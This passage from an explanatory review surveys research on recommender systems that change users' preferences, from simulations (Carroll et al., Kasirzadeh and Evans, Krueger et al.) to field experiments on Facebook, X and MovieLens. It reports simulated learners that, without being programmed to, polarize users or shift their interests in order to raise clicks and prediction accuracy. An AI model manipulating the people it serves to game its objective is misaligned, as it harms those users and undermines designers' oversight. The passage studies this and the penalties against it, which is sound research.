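| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans for the long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

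Without the penalty, the long-term planner gathered users in one region of the circle. By then they valued its posts highly, but the posts were worth about nothing by their initial preferences. The penalty raised the posts' value by those initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21 and cut measured engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Engagement fell by about 30%, although Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, and ended up lower than for a system that plans a single step ahead with no penalty. A company that earns money from engagement would have a strong reason not to adopt the penalty.

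Some of the improvement was inevitable, because the penalized system trained on the same scores used to judge it. A harder test used only the neural network's estimates in training and the true rules in evaluation. The penalized system still scored 5.61 by initial preferences, compared with −1.24 for the unpenalized one. The estimates were less accurate. For the unpenalized long-term planner in the table, the network's estimate of the score by initial preferences was 1.28, when the true score was −0.08. But the network ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one, which is what a designer would need to choose between them.

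The random feed is a questionable standard for natural change, because in the simulation it also moved users, toward the opposite side from the trained recommenders. A town that used this standard would have to estimate how the council's weights would change after it read 5 random facts about the flood. It would then penalize an AI for choosing more useful facts if those moved the weights further than the random ones would. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will sometimes penalize harmless systems. They also note that by "preferences" they mean whatever explains a user's choices at the moment, which may differ from what the user wants in the long term.

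### Learning to polarize a user

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that was given no information about users' opinions. They use "user tampering" to mean changing a user's opinions through recommendations to increase later engagement. Their causal diagram, like Everitt and colleagues' example of posts and clicks, allows for an incentive to do this.

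They also define what it means for a system to act on the incentive. They compare the system with a copy trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on what users later prefer. If the original would ever recommend something different from the copy in the same situation, it is exploiting user tampering. The definition would also suit a forecaster. A town could train a second AI with simulated councils whose weights never change, and check whether the two AIs send the same reports.

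In the simulation, a recommender suggested 30 posts to one of five users. Each post came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. At first, the "strong left" user clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that posts from the opposing side make people more partisan, as some studies of social media had found. Each right-wing post therefore made a left-wing user more likely to click on left-wing posts later, up to a limit of 75%.

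The recommender learned by trial and error, using Q-learning, a standard method. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter, it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and then it returned to left-wing posts. It treated right-wing users similarly but did not follow this pattern with the centrist.

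Annoying the user first, a strategy no one had to program, brings more clicks overall. Thirty left-wing posts at the initial rate would bring 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing posts were enough to push the user to the limit, they would bring 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 posts would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to reward the system for clicks predicted from a user's original preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if a user became interested in politics on their own, a system trained this way would still show them little political content. To distinguish that change from tampering, the designer would need to know how the user's interests would have developed without the recommendations.

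### Influence by selection between predictors

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* whether a system trained only to predict well could learn to change what it predicts. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behavior. For example, if a news site drives away users whose clicks are hard to predict, its predictions become more accurate even though it has learned nothing new. An incentive is hidden if acting on it would raise the system's score but the training method never leads the system to do so.

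A simple game shows how a hidden incentive can show up in a learner's behavior. In each round, a learner can cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in that round but raises it by 1 in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But the researchers trained the learners to maximize only the current round's reward, so they should defect, and with ordinary training they nearly always did.

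The result changed under population-based training, a common method that trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had cooperated in the previous round scored higher, so the method copied them. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although each learner still trained only on its current reward. Even without copying, Q-learning produced learners that cooperated 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs. This happened because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier choice.

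Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site that predicts which article a user will click on and shows that article at the top. They assumed that seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and that users who dislike the top article visit less often. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests further and faster and sped up the loss of variety among users. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The method increased these shifts only for systems more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a system has to be fairly good before it can benefit from shifts in its users.

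The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that the benefit of its influence would go to another learner. This worked in the simple tests but failed on the simulated news site.

These experiments give a reason for Bengio and colleagues' rule against choosing between saved predictors based on how they perform after release. A town that each year kept whichever of several forecasters had been most accurate would be running population-based training by hand. If frightened councils are easier to predict, the town would tend to keep forecasters that frighten its council.

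All three simulations show what an objective rewards if users' psychology works as the researchers assumed. Carroll and colleagues placed the attractive regions on the circle, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule for polarization, and Krueger and colleagues say that the shift on their news site happens "by construction". The learning systems did, however, learn to use these effects without being programmed to. Experiments with people are needed to measure how far real users shift.

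### Expected and actual film choices

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) measured what people believed about films separately from what they watched. They ran a six-month experiment on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that predicts how users would rate films but doesn't stream them. Its front page lists eight "top picks" with a predicted rating for each. The main analysis covers 1,006 users.

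For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and split them at random into three equal groups. The site could recommend films from only the first group. Surveys asked users how they would rate films from the first and second groups, and how sure they were. Films in the third group were neither recommended nor included in the surveys. The second group was necessary because asking users about a film also brings it to their attention.

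Among films closely matched on predicted rating, people watched about 1.2% of those in the group left alone, 1.4% of those in the survey-only group and 3.2% of those in the recommendation group, on the stricter of two measures of viewing. Attention alone therefore explains little of the effect of the recommendations. People were also more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about.

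Yet recommending a film had no detectable average effect on how sure people were about it, or on how close their expected rating was to the site's prediction. There was an effect only for films people had been unsure about. At the highest level of uncertainty, the estimates imply that a recommendation brought the expected rating about 0.06 stars closer to the prediction. The true effect may be larger, because the researchers could ask again only about films people still hadn't watched, and people strongly persuaded by a recommendation might already have seen the film.

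Aridor and colleagues interpret this as an effect of information, and the pattern fits people correcting their beliefs better than it fits their tastes changing. People with little to learn from the site barely responded. Recommendations also made people more likely to open a film's details page, where they could learn more. But the experiment didn't test whether recommending a film changed how much people liked it. On average, ratings after viewing matched what people had expected, which could be either because they had judged well or because their expectations influenced their ratings, as in the anchoring experiments.

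The researchers later released such data in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), which lets designers measure how unexpected a recommendation is to the person who gets it. A forecaster could use similar records to see which facts would be new to a council.

### Feeds during the 2020 US election

Two large experiments run with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed people's real feeds around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed consenting users the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language.

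Their political attitudes showed no detectable change, including in affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other.

The other experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. Their attitudes did not change noticeably on any of eight measures, which included views of the candidates, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out all but small average effects of this particular change to the feed.

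*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* measured reactions to single posts on Twitter. After reading posts chosen by the engagement algorithm, users tended to feel better about their own political side and worse about the other than after reading posts in chronological order. The paper leaves open whether these feelings last. It also notes that an experiment on some users can't capture how an algorithm changes what everyone else posts.

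### Switching X's algorithm on and off

If an algorithm changes people's attitudes early on, removing it years later might not change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and off on X, formerly Twitter. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned users to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of accounts they followed. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed.

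Among the 1,206 people who had started without the algorithm, those who switched to it moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of policy attitudes and current events. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also more likely to view Ukraine's president negatively (41% compared with 33%). Among people who had started with the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on these views. Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarization.

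The likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed them more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and those who switched to it were more likely to follow conservative activists. Those accounts stay in the feed when someone turns the algorithm off. By the end, a time-ordered feed would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who hadn't. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) raises the same problem with the Facebook experiments, which left people's networks in place even though years of recommendations may have shaped them.

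This explanation is uncertain because people had chosen their own settings before the experiment, and those who avoided the algorithm may differ in ways that make them react differently. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics, but differences in personality could still explain it.

The asymmetry matters for any penalty that compares users with a baseline. A designer might treat the time-ordered feed as the natural state, even though the accounts in it may already reflect the algorithm's influence. Similarly, if a council has read an AI's reports for years, one year without them wouldn't show what its members would have valued if they had never read any.

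### Twenty-three minutes, ten days and six months

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site like YouTube and manipulated its recommendations to lead people toward one-sided or increasingly extreme videos. Four experiments with nearly 9,000 people found limited effects on their political views. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of watching every evening.

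In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X without the company's help. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The experiment consisted of three days of ordinary use followed by seven with a changed feed, and 1,256 people completed it. Participants rated the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer of these posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, while those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder.

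The margins of error were wide, and the first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while reading, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't adjusting their answers to please the researchers. The changes had no significant effect on time spent, likes or shares.

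Stray and colleagues ran the longest of these tests. For six months around the 2024 US election, an extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people, apart from a control group. The extension had five versions. Two moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. Two others replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties or to contradict stereotypes about them. The last added news from a politically varied list of reliable sources.

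Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth toward the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. People became a little warmer toward the other party and a little cooler toward their own. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X, but each change was about 20 seconds a day or less. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

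The effect on polarization is statistically significant only at the 5% level, and polarization was one of ten main outcomes. If the ten outcomes were independent and none had really changed, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one result significant at that level. But the estimates for all five versions are in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues found a similar shift with a different method, so chance is not the most likely explanation.

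### Clicks, attitudes and preferences

None of the field experiments measured how much one outcome matters to a person against another while holding beliefs fixed. They differ in how close they came:

| Experiment | Length | Closest measure to a valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended films on MovieLens | 6 months | How people expect to rate a film |
| Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook | During the 2020 campaign | Views of the candidates |
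| Manipulated video recommendations | 23 minutes on average | Political views |
| X's algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | Ranking of policy areas |
| Hostile posts moved up or down on X | 10 days | Warmth toward the other party |
| Five rankings on three platforms | 6 months | Warmth toward both parties |

The ranking of policy areas comes closest to measuring values, because people rank the areas by how much they matter. But someone who has read many posts about crime may rank it higher because they think there is more of it, or because they care more about the same amount. Opinions about the war in Ukraine also depend both on beliefs about the facts and on values. Warmth toward a party is a feeling about people, and a false belief about what those people want can easily change it.

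Clicks are only indirect evidence of what people value. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines a model with two controlled experiments. In one experiment, rankings that rewarded engagement and adapted to each user increased polarization in what audiences consumed. But people may read more extreme material because a ranking shows it to them, without coming to agree with it or want more of it.

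The observed effects are much smaller than the simulated ones. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations moves the average person to about the 55th percentile of the comparison group, and a shift of 0.027 moves them to the 51st. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the unpenalized long-term planner moved almost all of its simulated users to the same place.

Much of this difference comes from how researchers built the simulations. A simulated user has one kind of preference, which only the feed can change, and the designers rewarded the system for changing it. Families, jobs and other sources of news also influence real users. Party loyalty took years to form, and the University of St.Gallen suggests that it may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. A simulated user's taste in posts may be more like a real person's taste in videos, which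 these political surveys didn't measure.

The two kinds of study also make different comparisons. The simulations compare users with their own starting point, or with how they would have turned out if shown random posts. Most of the field experiments compare one feed with another after years of use, so they can't detect any influence that both groups had already absorbed. Researchers designed the reordered feeds to reduce hostility, not to exploit what a system had learned about which changes in users would serve its objective, so small effects from those feeds can't show that the incentive in the simulations is weak. The X experiment tested a company's own algorithm, but it can't show whether the political shift helped the algorithm meet its objective, was a side effect, or reflected the preferences of the platform's owner.

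Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, though most people use social media on phones, and it couldn't change what politicians and journalists chose to post. Their prediction is plausible, but an experiment that assigns individuals to different feeds can't test it.

Even a small average shift can decide a close vote. If the river town's residents were evenly split over relocation and their support followed a bell curve, a shift as large as the one on X would change the result from 50–50 to about 55–45.
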